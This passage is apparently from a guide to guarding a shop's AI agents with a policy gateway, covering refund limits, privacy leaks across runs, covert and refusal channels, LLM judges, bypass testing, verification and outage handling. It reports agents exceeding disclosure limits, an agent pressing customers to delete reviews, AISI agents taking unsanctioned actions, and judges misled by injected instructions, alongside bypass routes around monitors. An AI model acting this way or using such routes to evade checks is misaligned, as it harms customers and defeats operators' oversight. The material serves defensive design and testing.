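A running total fixes this. If S is the amount a customer has already received today and C is the daily limit, the gateway allows a new refund of v only if

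S + v ≤ C

With a limit of EUR 1,000, the gateway allows two refunds of EUR 450 and denies the next, which would bring the total to EUR 1,350. This limit is a safety property, and Ray shows that a gate can enforce it with one counter per recipient per day. The shop still has to decide what to count. A total for each customer would miss ten refunds to ten accounts one person opened, so the shop should probably keep a company-wide total as well.

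Disclosures can add up in the same way. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar task in which the user had consented to each kind of disclosure, but only up to a total limit. An agent using the model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of the harmless control runs. An agent using Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

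A running total works only if every decision uses the same one. Companies often run several copies of a policy engine for speed and reliability. If three copies each keep their own total, each will allow two refunds of EUR 450, and the customer can receive EUR 2,700 under a limit of EUR 1,000. In general, n copies that don't share their totals can let through up to n times the limit.

Even with a shared database, refunds that arrive together, like the simultaneous transfers in AWS's example, can each pass if the copies read the total first and update it later. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* calls this stale authorization.

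*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, avoids the problem by checking the budget and reserving the amount in one indivisible step. Its totals include reservations for unfinished payments. The shop's gateway could do the same, and release a reservation only when the provider confirms that the refund failed.

If the copies lose contact with the database, the shop could give each one a fixed share of the limit. That would keep the total within the limit, but a third of EUR 1,000 is about EUR 333, so no copy could allow a legitimate refund of EUR 450. For refunds, it is simpler to fail closed until the copies can reach the database again.

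Reserving an amount also requires knowing it in advance. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that a cumulative limit can't stop a single expensive call from exceeding it, only the calls that follow. A refund request includes the amount, so the shop can reserve exactly that much. The cost of a call to a language model depends on the length of its answer, so the shop would have to reserve the cost of the longest answer it permits.

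### Leaks that no single run reveals

No counter can enforce the privacy rule. Pandey and colleagues explain why with the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy hour is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the same hour is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. Both times are free in both runs, so either offer is fine by itself, but comparing the runs shows that the offer depends on why the user is busy.

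They state the rule as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the task and other public input, and hi is the sensitive information the agent can read. D picks out the part of hi that the task allows to affect the reply, in this case the free and busy hours. α(obs) is what the agent discloses, ignoring differences that don't matter to the policy, such as wording. If two runs have the same public input and the same permitted part of hi, they must disclose the same thing.

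A monitor that examines one run at a time therefore can't catch a violation without raising false alarms. Any run compared with itself satisfies the condition, so no run is a violation by itself, and a monitor that never raises a false alarm can't flag any run. This is true regardless of how sophisticated the monitor is or which model it uses.

Pandey and colleagues illustrated this by having nine language models judge ten versions of the scheduling example three times each. Eight models approved every step of every version. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in three of its 30 trials, but also in one of 30 harmless trials. When the judges could read both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

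Those runs were constructed examples, and an agent may never behave that way. In 80 trials of a similar task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak the reason. But that result came from comparing runs, which none of the six surveyed guardrail designs does. When an agent's choices vary at random, two replies may also differ by chance, so a comparison needs many runs and gives only a statistical answer.

It is usually easier to keep the secret away from the agent that writes the reply. If the assistant received only a list of free hours, its offer couldn't depend on the interview. The shop can do this for most questions by having the records agent return only the fields the front agent needs, and only for the current customer.

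The records agent still needs access to every customer's orders. In 1973, Lampson described the problem of preventing such a program from passing on what it reads, which he called the confinement problem. He pointed out that a program can leak data through output it is supposed to produce, such as a bill, or through covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the load of a shared computer.

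In the shop, the records agent could leak information through the time it takes to reply, a covert channel that the gateway could miss even if it checked every word. Restricting replies to fixed fields and releasing them at regular intervals would reduce the leak but not eliminate it. The remaining leak is probably acceptable for order histories, but an agent that holds medical records or encryption keys should not share a machine or a conversation with an agent that strangers can talk to.

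### What a refusal gives away

The gateway can also leak information when it refuses a call. Suppose the front agent requests an order that belongs to someone else, and the gateway returns "not this customer's order". This reveals that the order exists, because an invented number would have returned "no such order". Labels that follow data from one call to the next don't catch this leak, because the agent has not read a protected record.

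*Causality Laundering* describes this fault as a covert channel in which the refusal stays in the agent's history and affects what it does next. The paper's Agentic Reference Monitor records every denied call as an event and treats the agent's next tool call as influenced by that denial. By default, it blocks that next call.

In a test, the monitor blocked all three attacks, which a simpler version missed. However, each scenario was designed to show one of the monitor's features, and only one involved a refusal. According to the paper, the method can block harmless calls that happen to follow a denial, and can miss a leak that the agent delays by a few steps.

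Those false alarms would be a problem for the shop because the payments agent's next call after a denial is often the right one, such as asking a manager for approval. The shop could instead give the same reply, "order not available", whether an order is missing or belongs to someone else, and write the real reason to a log that the agents can't read. It can still explain denials when the explanation reveals nothing private, such as "this refund needs approval".

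Wording every refusal the same way doesn't help when the refusal itself is informative, because the calling agent still learns the answer to a yes-or-no question from each allow or deny. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. The gateway should therefore count denials as well as refunds, and pause any session with an unusual number of denials.

### Whether a right can spread

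The shop might also want a guarantee about the future, for example that the marketing agent will never gain the right to issue refunds. The gateway can check who holds that right today, but it is much harder to determine whether anyone could obtain it through some sequence of permitted changes.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman added commands to an access matrix like Anderson's so that the matrix could change. A command first checks whether certain rights are present. It can then add or remove rights, or create or delete subjects and objects. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a given right could ever appear in a cell of the matrix that didn't already contain it.

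The proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and rights in the matrix record the symbols and the machine's position. The commands carry out the machine's moves, creating a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. The right in question appears only if the machine halts. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether it will halt, so none can decide for every such system whether the right will spread.

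This rules out a general tool that can always correctly determine what any set of rules for creating agents and passing on rights might eventually allow. The gateway can still check each call.

Restricting the commands makes the question answerable. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. That limit is too strict for most uses, because even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two changes. The question is also answerable if no command can create anything, since a matrix of fixed size has a finite number of possible states. Both versions can still take impractically long to solve for large systems.

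The shop already meets the restriction on creation if only a person can add an agent. If agents need to start temporary helpers, a simpler solution is attenuation, which means a helper can receive only rights that its creator already holds. If the helper can also delegate only to agents its creator could have delegated to, the shop only has to trace who may delegate to whom. If no path leads from an agent with the refund right to the marketing agent, the marketing agent can't get that right through delegation.

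A policy language can create a similar problem. Ray shows that no tool can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is zero. He also describes a more limited language that tools can analyze fully, in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed limits. This language is enough for the shop's daily refund totals and for a rule that stops all refunds after a manager withdraws permission.

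### Permitted acts with the wrong purpose

A policy engine receives facts about an action but not about its purpose. Suppose the front agent may email any customer with an open complaint so that it can send delivery updates. Its developers also tell it to improve the shop's ratings, and it starts asking unhappy customers to delete their reviews. The engine allows every email because the sender, the recipients and the number of emails are all within the rules.

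Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent can do more than anyone meant to authorize. He distinguishes it from a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents given internet access took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs without escaping their sandbox, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

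Narrower permissions are the most reliable fix. The front agent could send delivery updates from a template that has fields only for an order number and a date, so it could not ask about reviews. This works for tasks whose steps the shop can predict, but less well for answering complaints, where the agent needs to write freely and the same permission covers both helpful and harmful messages.

### Using a model to judge intent

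A language model can read the free text that a rule can't evaluate and compare it with the task. The main argument for using a model is that it covers cases nobody wrote a rule for. In Kairos's ordinary AgentDojo runs, the policy released 83% of effects by itself and the model decided the rest, with one wrong refusal.

The main argument against a judge is that it allows some harmful calls and blocks some legitimate ones, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Ray placed a small model as a gate in front of an agent's tool calls in 949 attacked runs. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, but the gate blocked 78% of all calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A second gate blocked only 12% of calls, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

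Kairos's better result may come from its stronger model, from the extra evidence that holding provides, or from using the model only where the rules give no answer. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which.

A low error rate can also be misleading over many attempts. If a judge misses a share β of harmful calls and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of H harmful calls gets through is

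1 − (1 − β)^H

If a check misses 1% of attacks and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is about 40%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that misclassifies a message once may do so every time. Blocking can also change what the agent does next. When Ray compared the same 389 cases with and without the small model's gate, five attacks succeeded only with the gate in place, and 34 succeeded only without it.

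The judge can also be misled, because it has to read the same untrusted text as the agent. Most of the 11 judges Ray tested missed more violations after he added misleading text to their input. In the adaptive attacks that still succeeded against Kairos, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by restricting the judge's authority. It decides only the effects that the policy defers, and it cannot release one that a rule forbids. If the model's answer is unreadable or the call to it fails, Kairos refuses the effect. The guarantee that every effect is checked therefore doesn't depend on the judge, but a wrong decision by the judge can still release a harmful effect.

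The shop could use a judge in this way for the front agent's emails. The gateway would hold each email briefly while the judge compared it with the customer's question, and doubtful ones would go to staff. Some bad emails would get through, and staff would spend time checking some good ones. For refunds, the shop should let a judge refuse a request or refer it to a person, but never replace the EUR 200 rule or a manager's approval.

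## Testing the checkpoint and keeping it in force

A policy engine can't enforce every rule, but the shop can test whether its gateway enforces the rules it has. Someone who didn't build the gateway should run the tests. They should use a copy of the shop with the same software, permissions and network rules, but with the payment provider's test account instead of the real one.

### Calls that should fail

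The tester runs a small program in each agent's environment to send a request to every other agent. Prompting the agent's model to misbehave is a poor substitute because the model may refuse, and then no call reaches the gateway.

Each request should be harmless and wrong in only one way. The request from the front agent to the payments agent could be for an unapproved EUR 201 refund on a test order. The request from the front agent to the records agent could be to look up a different test customer's order. No rule permits calls between the other four pairs, so any ordinary request will do.

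The tester sends each request twice, first through the gateway, where the policy should deny it, and then straight to the target agent's address. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which presents a control system for companies' agents, reports three direct attempts. The target refused a caller that had a valid certificate but lacked the credentials of the broker that normally makes the calls. A caller with no certificate couldn't connect.

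Direct attempts to bypass the checkpoint are usually the easiest to block. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' work against written requirements. The paper reports 1,628 tests of the system's boundary.

| What the tests tried | Cases | Bypasses found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
| Another path to the same effect | 176 | 2 |
| Different ways of handling file paths | 264 | 3 |
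| Starting another program | 132 | 4 |
| Fallback paths | 176 | 2 |
| Malformed requests, and tokens that were out of date or out of scope | 660 | 0 |

A tester who tried only direct access would have reported a perfect score. The system is not claimed to prevent bypasses on the paths that failed. It could check 110 of its 250 mandatory requirements before the agent acted. For the other 140, it let the agent act in an isolated workspace and checked the result before accepting it. The shop can't handle refunds this way, so it has to close any bypass the tester finds.

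The list of routes may also be wrong. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) placed a gate in the kernel of an operating system he had written. He first claimed that it covered all 123 routes from agents to the system. When he rebuilt the test and listed the routes again, he counted 59, including six that reached protected resources without passing the gate, and he withdrew the claim. The tester should therefore make a new list from the agents' permissions and compare it with the shop's original audit.

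A refusal doesn't show which check produced it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) notes that some of its configurations check a call in the agent's software before it reaches the sandbox, so a refused call may never have tested the sandbox. Son compared his test results with the gate's counters. The shop's tester can do the same for calls through the gateway, whose count of denials should rise by one with each refused call. For direct calls, the tester should switch off the framework's guardrails in the test copy and try again.

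A request can also take effect even if it returns an error message. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that counts attempts to operate a medical device and compares the device's recorded state before and after each request. The shop's tester should similarly check the provider's test account for refunds.

The tester also needs requests that should succeed, because a gateway that blocked everything would pass every test so far. *Who Holds the Pen?* tests each of its automated checks with valid cases, violations, missing or malformed data, and failures of something the check depends on. Of 278 candidate checks, 250 qualified to block an agent's work. Missing data is especially important to test in the shop, because Cedar skips the EUR 200 rule if a request has no amount.

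### Breaking parts on purpose

Next, the tester removes the wrapper from the refund tool and asks for an ordinary EUR 45 refund. The tool should fail with a visible error, and the provider should receive nothing. If the refund goes through, the tool has another route to the provider. If the refund fails but the agent reports success, a developer who forgot a wrapper wouldn't notice the mistake.

A test can pass because the protection works or because the test is faulty. Before testing his limits on file access, Khan set the kernel to forbid all writing and confirmed that a write failed. If the kernel feature had been inactive, the write would have succeeded and exposed the problem.

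The tester then stops the policy engine and requests another EUR 45 refund that the rules allow. If the rules forbade the refund, the tester couldn't tell whether the outage or the rule had stopped it. The gateway should refuse the request. It should also refuse when the engine is too slow to answer, when the gateway can't reach its database, and when the engine returns something unreadable.

Khan ran similar tests on SoundGate. The tool did not act when he had never started the gate, and when he killed the gate during a session, the next action failed too. After a restart, SoundGate released new work but still blocked a repeat of an action it had released before the crash. He also sent it 180,000 malformed inputs, and none caused it to release an action.

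The restart matters because a gate that loses its record of past decisions could pay a refund twice. SoundGate can save each decision to disk before returning it. When it restarts, it ignores an incomplete final record, which a crash can leave behind, but it won't start if an earlier record is damaged. The shop's tester should damage a copy of the gateway's log and see how the gateway responds. The tester should also reject and cancel held refunds to check the four stop promises.

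### Finding calls that were never checked

The tests cover only the routes someone thought to try. To find others, the shop can compare the gateway's log with the records of whoever received the calls. For refunds, it should use the payment provider's statement, because a payments agent that bypassed the gateway might not record that it did.

The gateway should attach a unique reference to every refund, and the provider's record should include it. The shop can then look for three kinds of mismatch:

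- **A refund with no release in the gateway's log.** Something paid it without a check, unless staff issued it by hand.
- **A release with no refund.** The request may have failed after the gateway released it, so the customer may still be waiting.
- **Two refunds with one reference.** The provider or the gateway processed the same request twice.

Staff need to keep a separate record of the refunds they issue by hand, or the first kind of mismatch will soon seem normal. The shop should make the same comparison for calls between agents, using logs kept at each agent's entrance. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* warns that a sandbox doesn't necessarily log every event, so finding no mismatches may only mean that a log is incomplete. To test the comparison, the tester can issue a refund directly from the provider's test account and confirm that it shows up as a mismatch.

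Protecting the gateway's log against changes is useful, but it doesn't reveal calls that never reached the gateway, because they have no log entries. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a firewall for agents' tool calls that signs each log entry and includes in it a hash of the previous one. If someone alters an old entry, the chain no longer matches. Son's log has a similar chain, but it starts again whenever the machine restarts, so the chain alone wouldn't reveal that an entire session was missing.

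### What 48 blocked attacks prove

The Aegis firewall attaches to the software libraries that agents use to call models. It sends each tool call to a gateway, which searches the call for 22 patterns associated with attacks or sensitive data and then applies written policies. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks.

A perfect score on 48 cases still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. Suppose the cases were a random sample of the attacks Aegis will face, and let p be the share it misses. The chance of seeing no misses in 48 cases is

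(1 − p)^48

This falls to 5% when p is about 6%, so the result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence. For any test with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of cases. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss, and showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound is much weaker for individual kinds of attack. Only two of the 48 cases were attempts to send data out, and two successes out of two are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%.

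Even the 6% figure is too generous, because Yuan and colleagues chose the cases instead of sampling them. They took the attacks from published techniques and earlier benchmarks, and a firewall that searches for known patterns should do best on those. They acknowledge that it may miss new variants. The score also doesn't measure complete mediation, and Aegis doesn't cover calls made outside the libraries it attaches to.

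Aegis also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, it would stop 120 of every 10,000, but because this estimate is based on only six errors, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 260. If ten of the shop's 10,000 calls were attacks and Aegis caught them all, more than 90% of its alarms would still be false at the 1.2% rate. Staff who reviewed them might start approving everything.

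All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that used "or" in their conditions, a pattern that resembles a common attack. An agent that never queries a database might therefore trigger none of these false alarms, while the shop's records agent could trigger many. The shop should measure the false-alarm rate separately for each agent, using its own recorded calls.

Repeating a test is less useful when the rule is fixed. If the gateway denies an unapproved EUR 201 refund once, sending the identical request a thousand more times adds almost no information. The tester learns more by trying EUR 200, EUR 200.01, a request with no amount, and the EUR 201 refund on every route.

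### What SoundGate's proofs cover

Formal verification can sometimes cover every sequence of requests, which testing can't do. Khan applied four methods to SoundGate's decision core, the small part that decides whether to hold, refuse or release an action.

| Method | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model of the core that handles one request at a time | Proved the safety rules |
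| TLC | Every order of events in a model with up to four runs and three actions in each | No violation in about 75 million states |
| TLAPS | The same model with any number of runs and actions | Proved the safety rules |
| Loom | The real code with two threads competing to use it | No failures in three test programs |

The first three methods study a model, so the real program could still behave differently. Khan ran the program and a runnable version of the model on the same random sequences, 12 million operations in total, and found no difference. By the 3/n approximation, that puts the rate of differences below about one in four million for operations generated the same way. He also compared them on all 14,580 possible steps in a system with two runs and two actions, and again found no difference.

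This work found two faults that ordinary tests had missed. Randomized tests exposed the first, in which a program could resubmit a held action without the flag that requires approval. The gate released the action but left the original request pending, so a later approval would have released it again. In the shop, the customer would have received two refunds. Model checking found the second fault, in which a late rejection left an action recorded as both released and rejected.

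Khan also checked that his tests could fail. He introduced five faults into the code on purpose, and the tests caught all five.

The proofs assume that every action with a side effect waits for the gate to release it. Under that assumption, they show that the gate won't release a rejected refund or release the same refund twice. But if the payments agent has a second route to the provider, a rejected refund can still go out, even though the proofs are correct. Verification therefore can't replace the tests run from each agent's environment, which check whether the assumption holds.

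The proofs don't cover the compiler, the operating system or the disk, which all remain in the trusted computing base. They also don't show that the shop's own rules are correct, so a proved gate would enforce a limit of EUR 2,000 even if someone had meant to set it at EUR 200.

### Delay and downtime

Aegis added a median of 8.3 ms to each call. If a task makes 20 checked calls, one after another, that comes to

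20 × 8.3 ms = 166 ms

Yuan and colleagues estimate that a model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so few customers would notice the delay from the checkpoint. One call in 100 took longer than 23.1 ms, but even 20 calls at 23.1 ms each would add less than half a second. The tests ran on a local installation, and a gateway elsewhere on the network would add travel time to every call.

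Using a language model in the check makes it much slower. Son's gate uses a model to check each tool call, which takes about 358 ms with his default model, so twenty calls would add about seven seconds. The gate runs these checks one at a time, so all the agents together can make only about 2.8 checked calls per second.

Downtime is probably a bigger cost than delay for the shop. A month of 30 days has 43,200 minutes. If a fail-closed gateway is available 99.9% of the time, it stops work for

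43,200 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes

PayPal reports 99.999% availability for its gateway, which amounts to about 26 seconds of downtime a month. The shop has to count the downtime of every component that a decision needs. If the gateway, the policy engine and the database are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, refunds stop for about 130 minutes a month.

Running several copies reduces this. Khan built a version of SoundGate with three copies that agree on each decision before releasing it. When he killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an earlier action. But agreement adds delay, and a typical decision took 21.5 ms with a simulated 10 ms round trip between machines. That delay is worth accepting for refunds, which don't need to finish in milliseconds.

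### When operators want to fail open

A company can tolerate 43 minutes without refunds much more easily on a quiet night than on the busiest day of the year. Two large companies faced this pressure in 2025, and both promised to make more of their systems fail open.

In June 2025, a faulty policy record spread to every region within seconds and crashed the service that checks requests to Google's cloud products. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, according to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google promised to isolate the service's functions so that requests could continue if one check stopped working.

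In December, an error in Cloudflare's rules software disrupted its network, which carries traffic for many websites. Engineers had switched off an internal testing tool, which triggered an old bug. According to Cloudflare (2025), the incident lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. Cloudflare said that in future, if a configuration file is corrupt, the system should return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it.

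Failing open makes sense for a check that scores web visitors, because most of them are legitimate and blocking them all does more harm than letting a few bad ones through. Failing closed makes more sense for refunds, because a customer can wait an hour for a refund, but the shop may never recover money it paid to the wrong person. A gateway that fails open also gives an attacker a reason to crash it.

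By 2026, Cloudflare had adopted the more careful approach of trying the last working configuration first, which it calls "fail stale". If that isn't available, its systems fail open or closed, as its engineers have chosen in advance for that case. The shop can do the same with its rules, but an old copy may still permit something that a manager has since forbidden, so the copy should expire after a short time, perhaps 15 minutes for refunds.

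The shop should also decide on its exceptions before an outage, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

| Call | What happens if the policy engine is down |
|---|---|
| Lookup of the current customer's order | The enforcement point applies a small built-in rule for up to one hour |
| Cancellation of a mistaken refund | The enforcement point allows it, because it reduces harm |
| Ordinary refund | It waits |
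| Urgent refund | Two named members of staff issue it by hand, up to EUR 500 in total per outage |

Under these exceptions, the enforcement point still holds every call from an agent and refuses anything the table doesn't list. The worst loss from urgent refunds is EUR 500 per outage, provided staff keep to the limit. If the whole gateway fails, the enforcement point fails too, so only the last two rows still apply.

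Staff also need to practice using emergency access. Cloudflare created backup ways to authorize access to 18 important services, then held a drill in April 2026 with more than 200 people. A shop with three agents needs only an hour and a checklist, but it should confirm that the emergency login works and that staff can switch it off afterward.

### Who can change the gateway

Someone with the right administrator account can change the gateway's rules so that every call still goes through the gateway but its checks no longer protect anything.

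A single setting can stop the checkpoint from blocking calls. AWS lets operators run the policy engine on its agent gateway in LOG_ONLY mode, where the engine evaluates every call and records whether it would have allowed it, but the gateway doesn't enforce the decision. This mode is useful for trying out new rules, but if someone leaves it on, refunds will still go through after the engine logs them as denied.

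AWS also offers the mode for individual rules, which is safer for most trials. The shop could test a stricter refund limit on real traffic while the EUR 200 rule stayed in force. The shop should still protect this setting, because switching the EUR 200 rule to LOG_ONLY would have the same effect as deleting it.

Less obvious permissions matter too. According to Istio's documentation, an account with permission to deploy traffic rules can redirect requests between services outside its own part of the system. A developer with that permission might be able to send the front agent's requests elsewhere without changing any refund rule.

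The shop should list who can change each part of the trusted computing base, then require a second person to approve each change.

| What someone could change | Possible result | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | A higher refund limit | A reviewer from finance, and tests that run before the change takes effect |
| The gateway's mode | Calls continue despite a denial | An alert whenever enforcement is off |
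| Network and routing rules | A route around the gateway | A second approver, and a repeat of the tests from each agent's environment |
| The provider's key, or the key that signs approvals | Refunds or approvals outside the gateway | Separate owners for the two keys, and replacement after any suspected leak |
| The logs | Missing evidence | A copy that the gateway's administrators can't edit or delete |

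No agent should be able to make or approve these changes. That includes coding agents, which may have permission to edit the files where the shop keeps its rules. A coding agent can propose a change, but a person should approve it.

Each version of the rules should have its own number, and the gateway should record that number with every decision. If the shop discovers a bad refund, it can then find out which rules applied, who approved them and which other refunds they allowed. SecurityWeek quotes NIST guidance that changes to a policy engine's configuration "must be logged and subject to audit."

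Kubernetes uses admission policies to decide which changes to accept, but a sufficiently privileged user can delete those policies. Kubernetes (2026) describes an early test feature that loads policies from files on the server's disk, so nobody can remove them through the normal interface. The server won't start if one of the files is invalid, and it publishes a hash of its configuration so operators can spot a server whose rules differ from the others. The shop could use such a file to stop anyone from deleting the network rule around its payments agent, but it would then need to watch whoever can write to that disk.

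New rules should go to one copy of the gateway before the rest, because the Google and Cloudflare failures both followed changes that spread everywhere within seconds. Withdrawing a permission is the exception. If a manager suspends an agent's right to request refunds, every copy should apply the change immediately, even at some risk of an outage.

The shop should rerun all the acceptance tests whenever it adds an agent, tool or network exception, because any of these can open a route around the gateway that didn't exist when the gateway passed. Between runs, a program can send one harmless but forbidden request from each agent's environment every day and alert a person if any succeeds.
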